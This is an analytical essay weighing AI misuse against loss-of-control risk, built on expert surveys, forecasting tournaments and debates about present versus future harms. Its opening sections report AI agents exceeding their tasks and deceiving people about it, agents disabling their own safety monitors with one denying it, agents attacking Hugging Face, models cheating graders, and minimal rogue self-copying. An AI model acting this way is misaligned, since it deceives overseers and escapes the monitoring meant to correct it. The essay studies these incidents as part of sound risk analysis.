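Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. They relied on evidence published more than seven months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack was not a loss of control by their definition, because people had a clear path to regaining control and took it. But the agents coordinated with each other and got around restrictions on a scale that nobody had reported when the review appeared, so its judgement about capability needs newer evidence to support it.

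In a June 2026 version of METR's catalogue, an agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody about it in 25 of the 44 cases. No agent had effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case. Some incidents came close to what an agent would need to set up a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning copies of itself running without permission. But METR thought the agents were far from able to keep such copies running against a determined effort to shut them down.

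Part of that picture was out of date by October. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from coding work at OpenAI. On 3 October, an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off safety alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. It may have taken its instructions too literally. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not. That is harder to explain in the same way, although the agent could have been wrong about what it had done. OpenAI said it did not yet have "a satisfying explanation".

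So failures of control that many people expected only later have begun. People have been able to stop the ones they know about, but some take a long time to notice. OpenAI took months to find several of the June incidents, and some companies disclosed breaches only after outsiders had discovered them. An agent that goes unnoticed for three months is not strictly beyond human control, because its developers could switch it off at any time, but in practice it can keep acting until somebody finds it.

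### What a record without a catastrophe can show

Many of the agents' breaches happened in cybersecurity tests, sometimes with safeguards removed, so released products may be less dangerous than these breaches suggest. But the deleted files and disabled monitors show that agents can also cause trouble in everyday work.

Neither record contains a catastrophe, which is reassuring but only weak evidence of safety. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be a 66% chance of seeing none in four years. At 0.5% a year, the chance would be 98%. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely should now put about 60% on the lower one and 40% on the higher one. Even this overstates what we have learned about the future, because the systems were much weaker for most of those four years than they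 are today.

Investigating near misses carefully would probably teach us more than waiting for disasters and counting them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the investigation of every serious incident, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. These researchers could then test Bengio's explanation by checking whether models stop cheating once graders stop rewarding it. If more capable models kept breaking out after developers had corrected the rewards, that would be much better evidence of greater danger to come than another reported incident would be.

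## What experts and forecasters expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 people who study or manage AI risks estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, including deliberate misuse, concentration of power and AI pursuing goals of its own. No AI catastrophe has been recorded, so estimates like these are one of the few ways to compare the dangers in numbers. They are still opinions, and they depend heavily on what people count as a catastrophe.

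### Catastrophe by 2030

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of answers ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems that nobody can explain.

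For each risk, experts individually divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risk, and again assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table shows the average chance they gave to catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030.

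| Risk | No new measures | Cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |

The most relevant comparison here is between "Weapons and cyberattacks", which covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and AI pursuing its own goals. The experts thought misuse slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but the gap of four percentage points is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for misuse runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, and the two estimates came from different groups of experts. "Dangerous capabilities" doesn't support either side, because it includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents.

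The experts expected cost-effective measures to reduce the chance of catastrophe by similar proportions for both dangers, a little under half for AI pursuing its own goals and about two fifths for concentration of power. One expert called concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it.

These probabilities look alarming partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is low. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If an expert added up losses over the whole five years, $20 billion a year would count as a catastrophe. Less tangible harms also counted, such as a global collapse of democracy. Saeri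 and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The experts also gave environmental harm a 12% chance of reaching the catastrophic level even with cost-effective measures, the same chance they gave weapons and cyberattacks. They were probably not thinking mainly of mass death in both cases.

Respondents may have been unusually worried, because many volunteered and they rated the risks they specialised in. But they answered before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. One participant, who doubted that AI could create its own goals yet, might answer differently now.

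*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT research team's summary of its own survey, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. That would be a good reason to act now against both misuse and misalignment. But the survey covers only the period up to 2030, so it doesn't show whether either danger will be greater afterwards.

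### Yearly rates from a 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts covers the whole century. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters. About half were experts, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams, and the institute offered prizes for good explanations.

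Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the median answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100. In this tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

We can use these answers to estimate the hazard rate in each period. The AI experts' median chance of catastrophe was 0.35% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. If there has been no catastrophe by 2030, the chance of one in the next twenty years is therefore

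(5 − 0.35) / (100 − 0.35) = 4.67%,

or about 0.24% a year. The table gives the medians and the yearly rates that follow from them.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly rate to 2030 | Yearly rate 2031–2050 | Yearly rate 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
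| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |

Both the AI experts and the superforecasters thought the years before 2030 were by far the safest. The AI experts put the annual risk in the 2030s and 2040s at about five times that of the 2020s. After 2050, the annual risk falls slightly in both groups' forecasts, except in the superforecasters' forecasts of extinction, where it is nearly five times as high as in the previous twenty years.

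In the experts' answers, the yearly risk of catastrophe is highest between 2031 and 2050. Only about 3% of the century's total risk comes before 2031, and more than half comes after 2050 because that period is much longer. If "now" means the 2020s, these forecasts contradict the claim that AI is most dangerous now, by either measure.

The forecasts are consistent with the claim that people are the greater danger. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, and the medians don't separate misuse from loss of control. A forecaster who expected somebody to start an AI-designed pandemic in 2045 and one who expected an AI takeover that year could give the same number.

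### Why the rates are only approximate

Subtracting the median forecast for 2050 from the median for 2100 can be misleading, because the middle forecaster may be a different person for each date. Suppose three people put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 1%, 5% and 6%, and the chance by 2100 at 20%, 6% and 7%, in the same order. The medians are 5% and 7%, so subtracting them puts the risk after 2050 at two percentage points. But the three people's own forecasts rise by 19, one and one points, so the median increase is one point.

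Only about 30 AI experts answered, and an average over fifty years would not show a short period of great danger. The peak between 2031 and 2050 also disappears among the forecasters who scored best. Nobody could check predictions for 2100, so the institute scored people on how well they predicted each other's answers. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts gave medians of 0.5% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, which imply a yearly rate of about 0.02% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.05% afterwards. The rate for the best-scoring superforecasters is also slightly higher after 2050 than before.

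That group of experts had only five people, and predicting what others will say is a different task from predicting what will happen. Hadshar notes that superforecasters may have scored well because they know each other and often discuss forecasts. So the result that later decades are more dangerous than the 2020s is fairly robust, but the forecasts don't show which later decades are most dangerous.

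The forecasts also depend on when AI becomes much more capable. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when asked to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. In this survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the economy just as deeply.

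When the survey extended the period to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate tripled to 3%, while the experts' rose only to 7%. The experts therefore expect nearly all of the extinction risk to come within a few decades of AGI, if it arrives by 2070. The superforecasters expect more of the risk to come in the following century, when people might have had generations to adapt.

### Eight weeks of argument

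The tournament left the two groups far apart, so the institute tried to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were experts. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

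The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years. From start to end, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would do severe harm in the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. Severe harm meant killing everyone, halving the population or making people's lives miserable. Part of this agreement comes from counting harms less severe than extinction. But Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups had very different expectations about how long AI would take to far exceed humans. Many sceptics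 accepted that AI would eventually become very powerful.

The sceptics in this project mostly expected the world to change slowly, which would put the danger from AI further away. They do not seem to have believed that present dangers are greater than later ones, although people often take a low forecast for this century as support for that view.

The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The worried participants noted that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had driven many large animals to extinction. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument like this one.

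Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was whether METR would find that AI could operate independently in the real world and resist being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If one of the best available tests would change views so little, the incidents of 2026 have probably not settled the argument for many people like the participants.

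### Biological attacks

Forecasts of human-caused epidemics come closer to measuring the danger from misuse alone. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and security experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over five years, those rates add up to about 1.5% and 7.3%.

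Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. By their own forecasts, the experts should have raised their estimate of the danger fivefold almost immediately. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, as the trial by Hong and colleagues later showed with beginners. A forecast that depends on a test score is therefore reliable only to the extent that the score predicts the risk of a real attack.

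The experts thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down to about 0.4%, so they saw most of the extra danger as avoidable. If they are right, working on biological misuse today could be worthwhile even for someone who thinks loss of control is the larger risk.

An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be thousands of times smaller than a catastrophe as the 2022 tournament defined it. The superforecasters in that tournament gave a median estimate of 0.8% for the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered disease by 2100, and 0.01% for extinction from one. For AI, their medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that they expected about one in 80 engineered pandemics on that scale to cause extinction, compared with nearly one in five AI catastrophes. Like many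 people who worry about loss of control, they seem to have thought that disasters from misuse usually leave survivors.

### Splitting the risk by cause

A scenario model can combine these judgements by estimating what share of AI catastrophes will come from loss of control and how often humanity will recover from each kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of catastrophes involve loss of control and two thirds have other causes, such as wars or pandemics that people start with AI's help, and that humanity never recovers from 60% of the first group and 30% of the second. Of every 100 catastrophes, 40 would then be existential, 20 from loss of control and 20 from other causes.

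In the model, people are twice as dangerous as uncontrolled AI if all catastrophes are counted, but equally dangerous if only existential ones are. If humanity recovered from all but 10% of the disasters that people caused, loss of control would account for three quarters of the existential risk. The model can't be used to determine which of these recovery rates is right, and there is no data to estimate them from because neither kind of catastrophe has ever happened.

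The split also doesn't show when each danger would arise. It is consistent with people causing most of the early disasters and machines most of the later ones, or with both dangers arriving together. To compare the risks over time, forecasters would have to give a separate probability for each cause in each period, and none of these surveys includes those estimates.

### Personal predictions in 2026

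Some people inside AI companies now give much higher estimates than the 2022 forecasters did. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone "within the next decade" was greater than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A summary at the top of that article changed this to "this decade", which would shorten the period from ten years to about four.

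Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* adds that Hubinger was giving his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. He therefore expects the danger to rise steeply within a few years. A 10% risk over ten years averages about 1% a year, but if nearly all of it fell in the second half of the decade, the rate would be about 2% a year in that half. Even 1% a year is roughly twenty times the yearly extinction rate that the tournament's experts implied for 2031 to 2050.

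Hubinger knows more about current AI than most of the 2022 forecasters could have. But he has not publicly explained how he reached his number the way tournament teams had to explain theirs. He also chose to work on this problem, presumably because he already thought it serious.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people hear "10%" from somebody in Hubinger's position and assume it is an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001% by 2030. Without numbers, people would still have to decide whether the danger was large enough to act on, and their disagreements would be harder to see.

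Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers not to give a single figure. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he told CNN that the chance of disaster is very low if companies and governments take the right path and could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong one. For instance, if the risk were 1% on the right path and 19% on the wrong one, and both were equally likely, the overall risk would be 10%, even though most of the danger could be avoided.

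Amodei wants the industry to slow down, but he has also said that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology. He therefore thinks that reducing the risk of losing control of AI might increase the risk from the people who control it. His company would benefit if people thought it should be in charge, so this part of his argument needs support from people with less at stake.

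### How long "now" might last

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive give a rough idea of how long the present period of human control could last, because control would probably become harder to keep after that. General AI would not necessarily end this period, though, since people might control it well.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades. In July 2026, the typical forecast on Metaculus, a website where anybody can make forecasts, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median forecaster on its panel put the chance of AGI arriving by then at 80%.

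Much of the difference may come from definitions. The institute asked about AI that is better than 90% of professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could be dangerous long before it met that standard, for instance if it was superb at hacking but mediocre at legal work.

The comparison between the two dangers depends heavily on the dates. In the earlier example with invented figures, the period of human control carried more risk than the step to superintelligence if it lasted longer than about ten years. The period would be shorter than that if control became uncertain in late 2032, and much longer if control lasted until 2050. Someone who trusted Metaculus could therefore think loss of control was the greater danger, while someone who trusted the expert panel could think misuse was, even if they agreed about everything else.

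This assumes that the yearly risk stays the same, which seems unlikely while attackers and defenders both get better AI.

### How well the forecasters have done

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in July 2025. AISI also underestimated AI progress on its hardest simulated network. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

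Forecasters have underestimated how soon AI capabilities would arrive, but in the laboratory trial they overestimated what people would achieve with AI. Far fewer beginners succeeded than they had expected. This is only one trial, but if capabilities arrive early and help amateurs less than expected, that would favour the view that loss of control is a more pressing worry than attacks by beginners. The same may not hold for attacks by skilled people, who may benefit much more from AI.

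The experts in the 2022 tournament were closer than the superforecasters on the mathematics question, though both groups expected the result later than it came. This doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe are also more accurate, because predicting when a machine will solve a problem doesn't require knowing whether it will have dangerous goals or how governments would respond. If AI is just arriving sooner than people expected in 2022, the safest conclusion is that some of the danger they expected in the 2040s could come earlier.

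Nobody will be able to score the long-range forecasts of catastrophe for a long time. The tournament's experts gave a 99.65% probability that no catastrophe would happen by the end of 2030, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%. Reaching that date without one would therefore be almost no evidence about which group to believe.

The MIT survey will be easier to check. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of reaching the catastrophic level by late 2030 if nobody took new measures, so the expected number of those risks reaching that level is at least 1.8. Saeri and colleagues warn against treating this as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because a single event could fall under several headings. But if none of the 24 risks had come close to that level by late 2030, and governments had done little, it would be reasonable to conclude that the experts had been too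 worried about the near future, though not that they were wrong about later decades.

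## Weighing present harms against future ones

Two people who accept the same forecast for every year of this century can still disagree about what to do first. One might spend the next million pounds on helping people whom an AI system has wrongly refused a loan, and the other on research into controlling systems that nobody has built yet. Part of this disagreement is moral. The first person may think that we owe more to people who are already suffering, without believing that AI is more dangerous now than it will be later.

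### Why present harms might come first

Present harms already have victims. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) wrote in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that experts had warned about these harms for years, and that attention to imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people AI affects today. They acknowledge uncertainty about the size of some harms, saying that nobody can be sure of AI's full environmental impact because the necessary data isn't public.

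Many of the people AI has harmed were already badly off, which seems to give them a stronger claim to help. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) questions whether extinction should rank as the most important AI risk. It predicts that misinformation, which was already doing damage in Kenya before language models, will matter much more in the global South. It also quotes a complaint that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". A company that has harmed someone also owes that person a remedy, whatever else it could spend the money on.

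Remedies for present harms are also easier to test. Someone who suspects a parole system of racial bias can compare its recommendations for black and white prisoners with similar records, change the system and compare them again. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American in 2023 that AI policy should rest on research of this kind. They complained that too much published work on AI comes from companies or industry-funded academics.

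These are good reasons, but a harm can be easy to measure without being large. People also insure their houses against fires that may never happen.

### Why future catastrophe might come first

An existential catastrophe would harm everyone, including the disadvantaged people who suffer most from AI today. Extinction would also be irreversible, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan can apologise and pay compensation.

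Preparation may also take longer than the warning allows. Suppose it takes ten years to learn how to control a dangerous kind of system, the system will arrive in eight years, and clear evidence of the danger will appear in six. Researchers who waited for the evidence would finish eight years after the system arrived. By contrast, a government that waited six years to correct a biased parole system would seriously wrong many prisoners, but it could still correct the system.

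Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in our choices. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns that a dogmatic longtermist would sacrifice the well-being of people today to prevent a prophesied extinction. But someone can worry about extinction without being a longtermist, since it would kill about eight billion people alive now. Whether counting future generations changes the decision depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much anyone can do about it.

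### Future people, distant years and tiny chances

In an invented example, a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first will certainly save 1,000 lives. The second will lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, which on average saves 8,000 of the people now alive. The second does more good on this measure even if future generations count for nothing.

If the second programme lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 100 million, it saves 80 living people on average, so the first programme is better. But suppose ten trillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. The second programme then also saves 100,000 future lives on average. Someone who counts those lives fully should choose it, while someone who thinks that failing to be born harms nobody should choose the first. If a future life counts for 1% of a present one, the two programmes are almost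 equal.

Discounting also changes the result, because it gives less weight to an effect the later it comes. At 3% a year, a death in ten years counts for about three quarters of a death today, and a death in a century for about a twentieth. Eight billion deaths in 500 years would count for about 3,000 deaths today. This rate makes little difference to the weight of a catastrophe in the next decade, but it gives almost no weight to distant generations.

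Economists discount future money partly because people expect to be richer later, so an extra pound will matter less to them. This doesn't imply that a person's life matters less because it comes later. A better reason to discount future benefits is that something else might kill everyone first. But if the chance of that is 0.1% a year, a benefit in a century keeps about 90% of its value.

Many people who accept all this still refuse to give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-100-million chance of saving trillions. Their reasons are practical as well as moral, since nobody can measure so small a change in risk. If the programme had a 51% chance of lowering the risk by that amount and a 49% chance of raising it equally, its expected benefit would fall by 98%. The practical objection is much weaker when the danger is large and researchers have a definite way to reduce it.

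### The *Nature* editorial and Huw Price's reply

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises their two main complaints. One was that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings technology companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes war more likely. The other was that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion.

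Huw Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the editors had ignored a basic rule of safety. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Emergency departments, for example, treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than responding to a false alarm. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the danger of extinction need far stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it.

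His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold weather on its seals. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests we should accept no more risk than in commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per ten million flights.

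He calls this a very crude limit, and it isn't obvious what should count as a flight. If each year counts as one, even the superforecasters described earlier exceed the limit, since their forecasts imply a 0.007% yearly chance of extinction from AI in the second half of this century, about 700 times Price's figure.

Price considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens something so terrible that even a minute chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet. By the same logic, anyone could stop any project by inventing a big enough disaster. He finds the objection reasonable in general, but replies that leading scientists put the chance of disaster from AI far above the tiny probabilities that cause the problem.

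Price gives a convincing reason not to ignore the risk of extinction, but not a reason to put it ahead of present harms, and he doesn't want to. He asks why we shouldn't care about both. A false alarm about AI also does more harm than one in an emergency department, because drastic measures against superintelligence could slow medical research or give a few people too much power. The editors' complaint about the effects of doomsday talk could be right even if the danger is real.

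### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023) warned that focusing on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators, the public and AI researchers from problems such as mass surveillance and disinformation. The best evidence so far on whether this happens is about the public.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style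 would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years and how much they would matter. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause these harms than to cause an existential catastrophe.

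One result, from the second experiment, did point towards distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale than the control group did, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher than the control group's, which could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the third experiment is compatible with a slight distraction effect but not with one as large as in the second.

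*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating these experiments as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Participants read a few headlines once, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. They also rated each danger separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another, whereas a government with a fixed budget has to spend less on one thing to spend more on another.

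Hoes and Gilardi also asked about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their main article reports only the ratings of AI's capability, likelihood and impact. None of their measures could show what funders paid for or which laws governments passed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

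Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of distraction in business and law. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump has since revoked, covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. They also take search data and continued funding as signs that interest in AI ethics grew or held steady.

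This is good evidence that politicians did not forget present harms. It is weaker evidence that there was no distraction, since nobody knows how many more laws or grants there would have been if people had talked less about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing to control a superintelligence. One of the seven also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI.

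If extinction warnings don't interest most people, they are unlikely to distract the public much from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to move them to act. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously, and some of them work for advocacy groups, but they recommend talking about everyday harms because they think this will create public demand for broader safeguards. If they are right, attention to present harms could help people who worry mainly about later ones.

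Present harms can also distract from future ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, note that some writers saw the COVID-19 pandemic draw governments' attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons. A run of AI-assisted frauds might likewise leave officials with no time to prepare for more capable systems.

### How present harms could lead to a later catastrophe

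Ranking present harms against future ones makes less sense if the present harms lead to the future ones. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a single superintelligence with control over everything important causes an abrupt catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. These smaller harms come from many ordinary systems that each affect a few parts of society, and damage in one part makes the damage in others worse.

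Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2035. Criminals use AI to break into household devices such as refrigerators and link them into networks that can attack larger targets. Deepfakes and propaganda have left people unable to agree on what is true, and automated trading has made financial markets unstable. An AI-driven attack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because their citizens no longer believe them, and dealing with their own crises makes it hard for them to help each other. Regional conflicts then grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

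Accumulated harm could raise a society's hazard rate, its yearly chance of collapse, even if shocks get no worse. Suppose a society can survive any shock below 100 on some scale, and larger shocks come about once a century. If accumulated harm lowers that limit to 60, and shocks above 60 come about once every twenty years, the yearly chance of collapse rises from about 1% to about 5%. The catastrophe would come later, but some of its causes would date from the years when people controlled AI and each harm seemed minor.

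One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience, because power grids, governments and food supplies mostly kept working. The same connections also let one country send vaccines or grain to another.

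A more serious problem is that the whole chain is very hard to test. It has many links and no known threshold, and the theory sets no date by which it could be shown to be wrong. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex too, and she wants researchers to simulate the chain. A simulation would help find weak points, but its results would depend on guesses about how strongly each harm affects the next. She sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less likely than decisive risk, but that isn't evidence that they are equally likely.

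Shorter causal chains are easier to check. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen treat AI as an existential risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to without being the catastrophe itself. Their standard example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not directly threaten humanity's survival but could lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons.

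In one proposed causal chain, social media companies use AI to choose posts that keep people's attention. False claims about vaccines spread, and fewer people agree to vaccination or quarantine, so the next pandemic kills more people. Researchers can test each step separately, for instance by changing what people see and measuring their willingness to be vaccinated. It would still be difficult to estimate how much this use of AI added to the risk of extinction. If it raised the chance of an existential pandemic from 1% to 1.2%, it would be responsible for only the extra 0.2 percentage points.

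Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also connect present competition to a later loss of control. Countries or companies that race each other may neglect safety, and if that habit persists until somebody builds AI with human-level general intelligence, people would be more likely to lose control of it.

Some present harms do not contribute to a later catastrophe. A company that uses a biased hiring system may treat thousands of people unjustly without making extinction any more likely. If governments dealt only with harms that might lead to catastrophe, they would neglect these people, so the moral case for helping them has to rest on the injustice they suffer.

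### Measures that reduce both dangers

Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023) that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. This is plausible for some measures, but others reduce one danger while increasing another.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on loss of control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security | Makes models harder to steal and networks harder to attack | Makes it harder for an agent to copy itself or break into other systems | Secrecy can hide wrongdoing |
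| Incident reporting | Warns other possible victims | Shows which failures are getting worse | Details may help attackers |
| Outside testing | Finds weak safeguards before criminals do | Finds unauthorised action before wide release | Tests can cause harm themselves |
| Restricting access | Leaves fewer people able to attack | Leaves fewer copies to watch | Concentrates power |
| Delaying stronger models | Keeps new tools from attackers, but leaves old ones in use | Gives safety research more time | Prolongs other risks |

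Security helps with both dangers because criminals and misaligned agents would exploit many of the same weaknesses. A company can fix a flaw in its network without knowing which of them would have used it. Securing a model's weights also stops thieves from removing its safeguards and makes it harder for the model to run where its developers can't switch it off.

A victim may report an attack before a developer knows its own agents carried it out, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Requiring companies to report both criminal attacks and unauthorised actions would also give researchers records they could compare. The most sensitive details could go to a regulator first, so that attackers could not copy a method before others had defended against it.

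Outside testers can check in one visit whether a model helps criminals, exceeds its instructions or treats some groups unfairly. But AI agents have attacked real targets during such tests, so testers need their own strong containment. They also need to be independent of the companies they test, or they may miss what those companies would prefer to hide.

### Measures that trade one danger for another

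Keeping a powerful model from the public makes it harder for criminals to use, but it also gives the owners exclusive access that could help them seize power. Restrictions are safer if they are temporary and if courts, regulators and rival companies can see what the owners do. A delay of a few months might give defenders time to repair their systems, but a permanent monopoly would leave everyone dependent on the good behaviour of a few people.

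A pause in training stronger models gives safety research more time but prolongs exposure to other dangers, including misuse of existing AI. If defenders use the pause to fix the weaknesses that people exploit with existing models, the risk from misuse may also fall. If only the most careful companies pause, less careful ones may take the lead.

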